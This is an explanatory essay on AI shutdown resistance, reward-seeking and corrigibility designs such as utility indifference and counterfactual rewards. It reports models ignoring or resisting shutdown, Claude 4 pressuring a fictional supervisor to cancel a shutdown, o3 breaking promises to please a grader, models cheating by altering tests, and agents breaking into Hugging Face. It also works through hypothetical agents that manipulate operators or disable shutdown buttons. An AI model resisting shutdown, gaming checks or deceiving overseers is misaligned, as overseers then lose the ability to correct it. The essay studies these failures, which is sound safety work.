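These rates are not comparable with Palisade's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted every response except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless ones such as looking around before complying, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance.

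The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well, even in Google DeepMind's environment, which suggests that the models are very sensitive to phrasing. Gemini's reasoning also contained signs of confusion about the test. When Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs. It failed fewer times after being instructed to allow shutdown, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those failures.

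Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive, although they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. But like the paperclip-making agent, a model could resist shutdown just to finish its task, without any drive to survive. Preventing a shutdown that comes after the task wouldn't help it finish, so this explanation also predicts the full compliance in the last row of the table.

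A commenter on their post made the related objection that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and that a strong instruction may outweigh this reasoning without removing it. One of the investigators replied that the results suggest only that the model protects a particular task someone gave it, and are not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The disagreement is about whether the reasoning would carry over to situations that nobody wrote an instruction for, and an experiment with one task can't settle that.

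The newest large test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers more situations. It inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents at work. The records covered 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). Seven models were tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

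Most models nearly always stopped. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on the software repairs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. Biyani and colleagues had also run the two benchmarks without any means of verification, and in a further test they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agent would read, where the correct response was to keep working. The results for the command-line tasks were:

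| Model | Did not comply, with verification | Did not comply, without verification | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A raw rate of non-compliance can mislead. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't verify, but it complied with every genuine request once it could check them, and it almost never complied with a fake one. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears more compliant when it can't verify requests, but it would also stop when nearly anyone asked.

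Doubts about the sender don't explain all of the non-compliance. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Non-compliance was rare, so these were fewer than 1% of all the tests there. Some of the non-compliance may come from the scoring, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in that collection, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In another 26%, the agent said that the task came first. That share was 12% for the software repairs, where the agent gave no reason in half of the non-compliant responses.

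These tests are also less direct evidence of manipulation than Palisade's. The agent responds after the request has arrived, so it can disobey the request but can't change the probability that someone makes it. Thorstad recounts a test by Anthropic that comes closer to showing manipulation, because Claude 4 tried to change a person's decision by pressuring a fictional supervisor to cancel a planned shutdown. The test still didn't establish that reward was the model's motive.

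### Being trained by a reward and wanting it

The theory of reward manipulation assumes an agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects. Training doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. It makes behaviour that earned reward more likely, but the resulting model may have no concept of reward. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. The agent wasn't trying to get the reward, even though the reward had shaped its behaviour.

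A model that has only learned rewarded habits can behave identically in ordinary use to one that pursues reward, but the difference matters most in new situations. The first model will repeat its habits even if they no longer bring reward, while the second will look for new ways to get it. The second might manipulate an event that never came up in training as soon as it infers that its reward depends on the outcome.

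In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They call the model's behaviour reward-seeking if it follows what the model believes the grader scores highly.

The team trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be a poor test because capable models may disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test and act accordingly, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the team's examples.

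A single false belief would still be ambiguous. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code, and the model starts using them. It may want a better score, or it may have concluded that users like double quotation marks too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If r_1 is the share of answers with double quotation marks from the first copy and r_2 is the share from the second, then

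$$\text{gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over its users. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. The team also used other harmless coding style choices and put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, its results for the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead, which the researchers attribute partly to weak training of that version.

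They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its choices between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the team's four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

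For a more serious choice, the team used a task that o3 could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed, the gap was also small early in training and large late. In the late snapshot, 87% was close to the rate before the team added any beliefs, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed the model's behaviour most.

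The rise might instead occur because later snapshots absorb the documents better or reason about them for longer. Højmark and colleagues tested several such explanations, and none accounted for the rise. The model's choices between other authorities changed only slightly, which also counts against these explanations because better absorption should affect every pair. It is harder to rule out that training on the documents changed something besides the model's beliefs. The evidence for a rise also comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and not from the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

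Redwood Research trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by rewarding solutions that passed automatic tests, and both models learned to cheat by altering the tests. This training apparently also made them more responsive to the grader in general. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to harmless coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

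Højmark and colleagues also summarise what developers and evaluators reported about other models in 2026. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was internally aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where the model never mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is stronger evidence than awareness alone, because it shows that the representation affects behaviour. The evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

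Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work. This is evidence that the agents cared about their scores. But they were trying to deceive the scorer itself, and there is no clear evidence that their reward depended on a separate event that they set out to change.

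### How an experiment could isolate the reward

The formula d(V_1 − V_0) suggests how to test whether expected reward causes manipulation. The experimenter needs an event that the model can influence, and has to change what the model believes each outcome is worth while keeping the task and instructions the same. A model that pursues reward should then respond differently from one that repeats a habit or misunderstands its instructions:

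| Change to the experiment | Model that pursues reward | Model with a fixed habit | Model that misreads its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap which outcome pays more | Pushes the event the other way | Behaves as before | Behaves as before |
| Make both outcomes pay the same | Stops if influence has any cost | Behaves as before | Behaves as before |
| Raise the cost of influence above the gain | Stops | May continue | May continue |
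| Clarify the instructions but keep the rewards | Continues | May continue | Stops |

The swap is the most informative change, because neither a habit nor a misunderstanding explains why a model would reverse direction. The last row is less decisive, because a model might believe that its grader penalises disobedience, and a clearer instruction would then also change the reward it expects. This is one reason why Google DeepMind's results can't settle what motivates the models. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task has a similar problem, since it removes both the benefit of staying on and the conflict between instructions.

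The experimenter must also separate reward from what people want. If a model believes that its grader gives more reward when a user presses a button, it may infer that the user would like to press it. The model should instead believe that the user wants one outcome and the grader rewards the other, as in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

Krueger and colleagues' simple games come close to this standard, because context swapping removed the benefit to the learner and little else. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot manipulated only the users who rewarded it, so the ratings probably shaped its behaviour during training. To show that the chatbot was pursuing ratings, the researchers would have had to change its beliefs about what users reward, without further training on ratings, and see whether its advice changed. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs in this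 way, but those models chose between coding styles or between honesty and completing a task, and had no separate event to cause or prevent.

Combining that method with a shutdown test would fill the gap. Researchers would teach one copy of a model that its grader gives more reward when a run ends early, and another copy that the grader gives more when the run continues. In each case, the operator would want the opposite. If the first copy then tried to bring about the shutdown and the second tried to prevent it, expected reward would be the most likely cause. A null result would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to recall the new beliefs in complicated tasks. Even a clear reversal would not show whether the model values reward for its own sake or wants a good score so that its developers don't modify it.

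## Can a compensating payment make the agent indifferent to the event?

The manipulation incentive d(V_1 − V_0) disappears if both outcomes are worth the same to the agent, however far it could move the probability. A designer can make them equal by adding a compensating payment C to the agent's reward whenever the event happens:

$$C = V_0 - V_1$$

If an agent expects a reward of 10 when nobody presses its shutdown button and 2 when somebody does, the compensating payment for a press is 8. The agent then expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it. If it expected 15 after a press, the payment would be −5. Fire insurance that covers the exact loss works the same way, except that the agent's payment is only a number in its calculations, so nobody has to fund it.

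A fixed shutdown reward has to be almost exactly right if manipulation is easy, and it becomes wrong when the agent's prospects change. A compensating payment replaces the fixed number with a rule that adjusts to those prospects. If the value of carrying on rises from 10 to 1,000, the payment rises from 8 to 998, and the designer doesn't have to know either figure in advance.

The hard part is defining V_0, because once somebody has pressed the button, V_0 is the value of something that didn't happen. The proposals differ mainly in how they estimate that value.

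### Armstrong's original formula

In 2010, Armstrong defined the payment for a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement wired to explosives so that X = 1 almost certainly sets them off. His formula sorts all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. In a group E, the worlds where X = 1 form the set E_1 and those where X = 0 form E_0. U(E_1) and U(E_0) are the average utilities in the two sets, where utility plays the part of reward. For every world ω in E_1, the AI's utility changes from u(ω) to

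$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

and all other worlds keep their old utility. The average of v over E_1 is U(E_1) − U(E_1) + U(E_0), which is just U(E_0). The AI therefore expects the same utility whichever way X turns out, and Armstrong proves that its decisions before X don't depend on the probability of X.

The payment varies with the history. For example, an AI with one factory might expect a reward of 10 if the explosives don't go off and 2 if they do, while an AI with two factories expects 20 and 2. The payment is then 8 for the AI with one factory and 18 for the AI with two. Worlds in E_1 with the same history receive the same payment, so the AI's preferences among them don't change.

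Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed and never reaches zero. If the AI worked out that X = 0 was impossible, U(E_0) would be an average over no worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

People probably can't sort possible worlds into the right groups, so the AI would have to do it. Armstrong offered a partial check. The two averages also match for any collection of groups, so someone with only a crude version of the AI's utility function can test whether the averages agree. He expected an AI that redesigns itself to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but warned that it might also do something that defeats the purpose, such as raising the value of defection in worlds where X never happens and the formula doesn't apply.

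### Paying the agent when somebody presses the button

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to the shutdown button by making the press itself the event. Let u be the task reward, s the reward for shutting down, and a the agent's first action. The agent's combined reward U is

$$U = \begin{cases} u & \text{if nobody presses} \\ s + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = E[u \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[s \mid \text{press}; a]$$

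The first term of f compensates the agent for the task reward it loses, and the second cancels whatever it expected to gain from shutting down.

The definition of f is not circular, even though it uses the agent's expectations, which depend on what the agent will do after a press and therefore on U, which contains f. Since f depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to every option that remains after a press. The agent then chooses by s alone, so it shuts down.

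The payment also removes the need to find the right shutdown reward. In the earlier example, manipulation lowered the value of normal work from 10 to 9. With the payment, behaving normally is worth 10 in total and manipulating is worth 9, whatever s is and however much the manipulation changes the odds. Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that the agent will not give up even a little task reward just to change the probability of a press.

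### Moving the robot from the door to the bar

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *corrective reward* for an agent that works for one reward function, R, until time t and for another, R′, afterwards. Their aim is a seamless transition, in which the agent neither resists the change nor prepares for it. Just after the change, the agent receives

$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi, h)$$

Here h is the history so far, V\* is the most the agent could expect under R if it kept working for R, and the last term is what it expects under R′ from its own policy π.

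Their Theorem 17 states that the agent's policy is the best one for R before the change and the best one for R′ after it. Once the change is over, the agent has already received C and can affect only R′. Before the change, the agent's expected total is the average of

$$V(R', \pi, h) + V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi, h) = V^*(R, h)$$

so it acts to put itself in the best position for R, as if it would go on working for R indefinitely.

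For the wristband robot, R is the door reward and R′ is the bar reward. Each wristband will bring the robot 1 point at the bar, so the corrective reward takes 1 point away as the customer leaves the door:

| Policy at the door | Expected reward without correction | Expected reward with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge people by their looks | 149/300 | −1/300 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 99/100 | −1/200 |

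The two policies now differ only in their risk of penalties at the door, so the robot judges people by their looks. At the bar, it still serves everyone with a wristband, because the deduction has already been made and each drink earns a point.

*Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) gives one formula for all these payments: the value of the old reward under the old policy minus the value of the new reward under the new policy. The formula also covers cases where people override an agent's actions without changing its reward. In those cases, the payment is zero for some learning algorithms.

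### The lottery argument

Soares and colleagues' version has a serious flaw, which a short calculation reveals. Let q be the chance that nobody presses if the agent takes action a. Its expected reward is

$$E[U; a] = q\,E[u \mid \text{no press}; a] + (1-q)\big(E[s \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a)\big)$$

Substituting the definition of f turns the large bracket into E[u | no press; a], so

$$E[U; a] = E[u \mid \text{no press}; a]$$

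The probability q has dropped out, as the designers wanted. But the agent now chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press. It averages task reward only over the cases without a press, so it can raise that average by arranging for a press in all the cases where task reward would be low.

Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and people press the button half the time. The agent could instead spend everything it has on a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It could also build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

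| Plan | Chance of no press | Expected reward without a payment | Payment for a press | Expected reward with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 1/2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Ticket only | 1/2 | 1.05 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Ticket and device | 1/2,000 | 2.05 | 98 | 100 |

With the device, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket has won, so the agent values the plan at 100. When the ticket loses, the agent shuts down and collects 2 plus a payment of 98. The payment was meant to make up for what the agent gives up by shutting down, but when its ticket has lost, it gives up nothing.

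Soares and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss. An agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 to the agent, but building an arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10. If there is already an arm that presses the button after heads, the agent wants to remove it. The payment therefore gives the agent a reason to cause some presses and prevent others.

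This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the agent gains by matching presses with bad luck, not from the change in q. The chess agent similarly gained by matching each goal with the colour that made it easy.

An agent that switches itself off after losing a bet is useless but fairly harmless. Soares and colleagues are more worried about an agent that can't press its own shutdown button. It could commit to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases. If people tended to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

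### Tying the payment to a chance event

Armstrong's original formula avoids the lottery problem if the agent can't influence the chance event. To apply it to a button, suppose the signal from the button travels along a wire that fails once in a million times. The agent switches to the shutdown reward only if somebody presses and the signal arrives. In that case its payment is

$$E[u \mid \text{press, signal fails}; a] - E[s \mid \text{press, signal arrives}; a]$$

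If somebody presses, the agent now expects E[u | press, signal fails; a] whether or not the signal arrives. When the wire's failures are independent of everything else, this is what the agent would have earned by carrying on after the press. An agent with a losing ticket would have earned nothing, so the plan with the ticket and device is worth only 0.1 and the agent prefers normal work.

An agent that can tamper with the wire can bring the problem back by making sure that somebody presses and that the signal fails only if the ticket wins. The plan is then worth 100 again.

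Even if nobody can tamper with the wire, the agent still acts on a false probability. It gives no weight to the case in which somebody presses the button and the signal arrives, although the signal nearly always arrives after a press. Suppose the agent has assets worth 10 and offers a businessperson a bet in which it will have its own button pressed. If the signal arrives, the agent hands over all its assets, and if the signal fails, it receives 100.

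The businessperson expects to gain almost 10 and accepts. The agent values the bet at 110 because the payment makes up for its losses if the signal works, so it counts only the case where the signal fails. But it loses everything 999,999 times in a million. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs and to take bad gambles.

The bet also undermines the purpose of the payment, since the agent gains 100 by its own reckoning if it gets someone to press the button. Forbidding bets would not be enough, because many ordinary decisions have the same structure. For example, the agent might spend heavily on preparations that are useful only if the wire breaks.

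### Valuing the lost work at the moment of the press

The holder of a losing ticket received too much because the payment depended on how the agent would have done in other, luckier cases. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* instead calculates the payment from the state of the world, x, when somebody presses the button:

$$f(x) = V(R_N, x) - V(R_S, x)$$

Here V(R_N, x) is what the agent could still earn from that point if it kept R_N, its normal reward, and V(R_S, x) is what it could earn under R_S, the reward that applies after a press. If the ticket has already lost, V(R_N, x) is 0, so the payment is −2 and the agent ends up with 0. The plan with the ticket and device is again worth 0.1. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward has the same advantage, because it depends on the actual history.

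The paper tests its formula in a simulated factory that makes 10 cars per time step. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while each electric car always earns 1. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can make one car fewer and lobby for an earlier or later press instead. Without the payment, the agent lobbied to delay the press, and when its lobbying was effective enough, people never pressed the button during the 25 steps. With the payment, it made petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, and it never lobbied, even when one lobbying action could have moved the press by five steps.

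The agent still plans as if its normal reward will continue. In one simulation, it gave up a step of production just before the press to improve an assembly line that it then never used. An outsider who knew when the press was coming could presumably exploit this by selling the agent useless equipment.

The agent is also indifferent only to the change of reward, not to side effects of the press. It was willing to press or disable the button if doing so raised production by even 1% for one step.

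### Keeping the shutdown working

People want an agent to leave the button alone, and they also want pressing it to keep working as the agent builds machines, writes software and changes itself. Soares and colleagues prove that their payment gives the agent no reason to make sure that pressing the button keeps working.

In their example, the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, at a slight cost to its task. The numbers might be:

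| | Task reward if nobody presses | Shutdown reward if somebody presses | Payment for a press | Expected reward with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Machines stop | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |

To gain 0.01, the agent builds machines that ignore the button. The −1,000 should have deterred it, but the payment compensates it for the runaway machines as well as for its lost work. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent prefers an action that is better for the task by any amount, however much worse that action makes the shutdown.

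Soares and colleagues think this is harder to fix than the lottery problem. They wanted an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour and otherwise pursues only its task. But preserving that behaviour means doing less well at the task, and an agent that cares only about its task until the shutdown button is pressed will never accept that.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* addresses this by adding a penalty to the normal reward. The agent loses 10,000 in any state from which it could no longer earn at least 5 under the reward that applies after a button press. The penalty applies before the press and also in the imagined future used to calculate the payment, so it gives the agent no reason to change the timing of the press.

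In one simulation, the agent would lose its ability to make electric cars at step 10 unless it prevented this at step 3, which meant making one car fewer. With only the payment, it didn't prevent the loss and stood idle afterward. Adding the extra term made it give up the one car to keep the ability. The term also made it choose a second assembly line that could be stopped over one that cost the same but couldn't be, whereas the payment alone left it indifferent between them.

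But the term protects only what the reward after a press measures, which is the number of finished petrol cars. The agent therefore has no reason to ensure that a line producing only petrol engines can be stopped. The paper assumes, without proving it, that advanced agents would usually want to keep control of the machines they build anyway, since their own plans may change.

What the paper does prove is that its agent acts exactly like one with only the normal reward before a press, and exactly like one with only the other reward afterwards. The proof has three main assumptions:

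- The agent can always act optimally without altering its reward function, and nothing else alters it.
- The reward for an outcome doesn't depend on which reward function is stored in the agent.
- The rest of the world doesn't respond to which reward function is stored there.

The last assumption would fail if, for example, people inspected the agent's reward function and reacted to what they found. The paper notes that later work by the same author describes an agent that provably meets all its requirements but is still less open to correction than people would like.

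*Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor, drops the payment. The agent imagines that somebody else sets the button, first to "not pressed" and then to "pressed", and chooses the policy with the highest total:

$$E[u \mid do(\text{no press})] + E[s \mid do(\text{press})]$$

The notation *do* means the button's state is set from outside, so it gives no evidence about whether a ticket won. The lottery plan then scores 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, compared with 12 for normal work. Machines that ignore the button score 10 − 1,000 = −990, and machines that stop score 11.99. The agent therefore prepares for a press but has no incentive to make it more or less likely.

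### Keeping the operators informed

A working shutdown button helps only if people know when to press it. Carey and Everitt separate three requirements. An agent is *obedient* if it always shuts down when asked. Its operator is *vigilant* if they ask for a shutdown whenever they should expect to be worse off letting the agent continue. The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would not leave the operator worse off than a neutral baseline, which rules out an agent that makes itself too important to switch off. They prove that if all three requirements are met, the agent does the operator no harm on average.

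They also prove that the payment used by Soares and colleagues can produce a slightly weaker form of this behaviour, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise. But the proof assumes that an agent pursuing its task as if nobody will press the shutdown button also keeps its operator vigilant, that the agent never loses the ability to obey, that both instructions always remain possible, and that shutting down is always harmless.

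Without the assumption about vigilance, an agent with the compensating payment can harm the operator, as a counterexample shows. An operator is equally likely to want the agent on or off and, left alone, asks for whichever they want. The agent can manipulate the operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they want and so lose 4. Manipulation also brings the agent a small extra task reward. An agent with the compensating payment manipulates the operator to get that reward, then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The operator loses 1/4 on average, but would have lost nothing by switching the agent off immediately.

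A chatbot rewarded for long conversations could fail in this way if hiding its mistakes kept people talking. It would be indifferent to whether they asked it to stop, but they would be less likely to know they should. Causal indifference doesn't help, because its proof also assumes a vigilant operator. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference leads to the same manipulation in the counterexample.

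Carey and Everitt propose requiring obedience, vigilance and caution directly, and letting the agent maximise its reward only among policies that satisfy all three. This works by definition if such a policy exists. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the operator, and designers who could specify that could give it to the agent as its goal. Carey and Everitt therefore look for methods that approximate these requirements without that knowledge, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and tools that detect lying.

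Nayebi's agent, whose weighted rewards came up in the discussion of penalties, ranks the off switch and honesty above its task instead of being indifferent to shutdown. It therefore wouldn't accept an extra 0.01 of reward for building machines that ignore the switch. A compensating payment gives the agent no reason to be honest and requires it to estimate the reward it would otherwise have received. But the payment adjusts to a task of any value, whereas Nayebi's proof needs a limit on the task reward.

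### Deleting the payment

An agent that can modify itself might remove the payment from its own reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose any expected reward, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward:

$$C = V^*(R, h) - (1-\varepsilon)V(R', \pi, h)$$

They expect this to make the payment more stable, and think the agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

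For the wristband robot, ε has to be very small. When a customer looks underage, the drink reward the robot can gain by giving them a wristband is 297 times the extra penalty it risks, so if ε is above 1/297, it goes back to giving everyone a wristband. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tried a similar compromise by giving the agent only 90% of the correction. Even without the extra term, the agent then built the stoppable assembly line, but it also started lobbying again, less than before.

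The same paper argues that an agent can have a reason to keep its payment. In its model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent judges any future version of itself by its current reward function. A version with a different reward function would usually act in ways that score lower under the current one. In simulations, the agent rejected changes to its rewards that would have made its behaviour worse, and was indifferent to changes that made no difference.

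However, this protection was weak. When the simulation offered the agent free petrol cars to delete the payment, it refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the press. With an added penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent required about 5,000 cars. A very large penalty might lead the agent to spend enormous resources guarding its reward function against unlikely accidents, such as a giant meteorite. It also makes the agent easy to blackmail, because it would hand over two cars to anyone who made even a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

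### Several agents at once

A payment that makes an agent indifferent to its own shutdown doesn't make it indifferent to other agents' shutdowns. In *Indifference* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of two self-driving cars that train on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice, which won't be on the track on race day.

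Suppose Car 1 has a 60% chance of winning, Car 2 has a 40% chance, and a win is worth 1. If Car 2 forces Car 1 onto the ice, the controllers brake Car 1 and Car 2 is certain to win. Car 1 receives a payment of 0.6 for its lost chance, so it has no reason to resist. Car 2's expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1, so it has a strong incentive to do this again, and Car 1 eventually learns to force Car 2 onto the ice too.

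Armstrong's solution is to correct every agent's reward whenever any agent's reward function changes:

| | Expected reward before braking | Expected reward after braking | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither car now gains by forcing itself or its rival onto or off the ice. The general version allows a different change in the reward functions at every time step. Armstrong proves that each agent in this version acts as if everyone's current reward functions would never change.

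The proof relies on a shared definition of optimal behaviour for several agents, and each agent must be able to work out its best policy under it. In a comment on the post, David Manheim objected that designers would need to know a great deal about every agent, and that an agent that joined later could break the others' indifference. He added that designers who can calculate another agent's rewards well enough to correct for them may also be able to hijack that agent.

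## Can the reward depend on an event that the agent cannot change?

Designers can tie the reward to something that the agent can't influence, instead of using a compensating payment to make influencing an event worthless. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates this with an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can find out its goal but can't change it. If its goal is whatever somebody will write there in the next hour, it can write its own goal. A third option is to make its goal whatever somebody would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it gains nothing by doing so because the message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

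A condition is *counterfactual* if it concerns what would have happened in different circumstances. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two counterfactual rewards and a related method, effective disbelief. They try all three on the wristband robot. Without them, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

### The policy counterfactual

The policy counterfactual replaces a riggable event X with a new event Y, which is that X would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy π_0 from the start. To find the probability of Y, the agent estimates how the world was at the start, works out how likely X would have been from there under the default policy, and takes the average:

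$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0)$$

Here, s is a possible starting state and h is the history so far. The agent's actions can give it evidence about the starting state, but they can't change a past state, and the designers have fixed π_0, so Y is unriggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that Y is also uninfluenceable, which rules out tricks like the chess agent's goal swap.

For the robot, the default policy is to ask everyone for ID. Every adult would then get a wristband and nobody else would, so the probability of Y is just the probability that the customer is an adult. The drink reward becomes

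$$I_{drink}(2I_Y - 1)$$

The robot now gains by serving people who are probably adults and loses by serving people who probably aren't. Giving a teenager a wristband doesn't change their age, so the robot can no longer earn drink rewards that way. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the people it believes to be adults.

The default policy can earn a low reward, because the robot never has to follow it. For example, asking everyone for ID would earn the robot −1 on average. But the designers must trust it to pick out the right people. If the default were to give everyone a wristband, Y would nearly always be true and the robot would serve teenagers.

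The agent must also predict the results of the default policy using its own model of the world. If the model is wrong, the agent still has no incentive to manipulate Y, but Y may not be the condition the designers wanted. A robot that wrongly believed most teenagers carry convincing fake ID would conclude that they would have received wristbands, and would serve them.

The biggest drawback is that people lose control of the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is unsuitable if people want to use X to direct the agent in the real world. Suppose X is a press of the shutdown button and the default policy is to stand still. People would have no reason to shut down a machine that was standing still, so Y is almost certainly false. If the agent starts causing damage and somebody presses the button, the press doesn't change the agent's reward.

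### The causal counterfactual

The causal counterfactual gives control back to the real event. It ties the reward to rare chance events that the agent can't tell from the real one. Y_1 stands in for X happening and Y_0 for X not happening, and the reward is

$$R = I_{Y_1}R_1 + I_{Y_0}R_0$$

Both stand-ins must be unriggable, and they must meet three further conditions:

- The probability of Y_1 is never higher than the lowest probability that the agent could give X, and the same holds for Y_0 and the absence of X.
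- Y_1 is statistically independent of R_1, and Y_0 of R_0.
- The agent can never rule out both Y_1 and Y_0.

Once it is certain that X has happened, the first condition makes the probability of Y_0 zero. The agent's expected reward is then the probability of Y_1 multiplied by its expected reward under R_1. It can't change that probability, so it maximizes its expected reward under R_1, however unlikely Y_1 is. If it is certain that X has not happened, it maximizes its expected reward under R_0. The agent's behavior therefore depends on whether X has happened, but it has no reason to cause or prevent X because its reward comes only from the stand-ins.

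At the concert, staff recheck one customer in a hundred. Y_1 is the event that the customer is an adult whom staff recheck, and Y_0 is the event that the customer is underage and staff recheck them. After a recheck, an adult has a wristband and an underage customer doesn't, whatever the robot did. The robot finds out about a recheck only if staff correct a mistake, so it can't tell a rechecked wristband from one that staff didn't recheck.

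Suppose a customer looked adult, received a wristband and still has it at the bar. Half of all customers are adults, and two in three look their age. An underage customer keeps the wristband 99 times in 100, because staff check the other one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this customer is an adult is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{99}{100}} = \frac{200}{299}$$

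Staff check one adult in a hundred, so Y_1 has a probability of 2/299. Y_0 has a probability of zero, because a checked teenager would have lost the wristband. Serving a drink is therefore worth 2/299 to the robot, which is small but positive, so it serves the customer. If the customer looked underage and has no wristband, the probabilities are reversed and serving a drink would be worth -2/299.

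Of every 300 people at the door who look adult, two are adults whom staff will check. These two will have wristbands at the bar even if the robot refuses them one. The drink reward therefore adds 2/300 to the value of every action, so the robot chooses by the door reward alone and judges people by their looks, as the designers intended.

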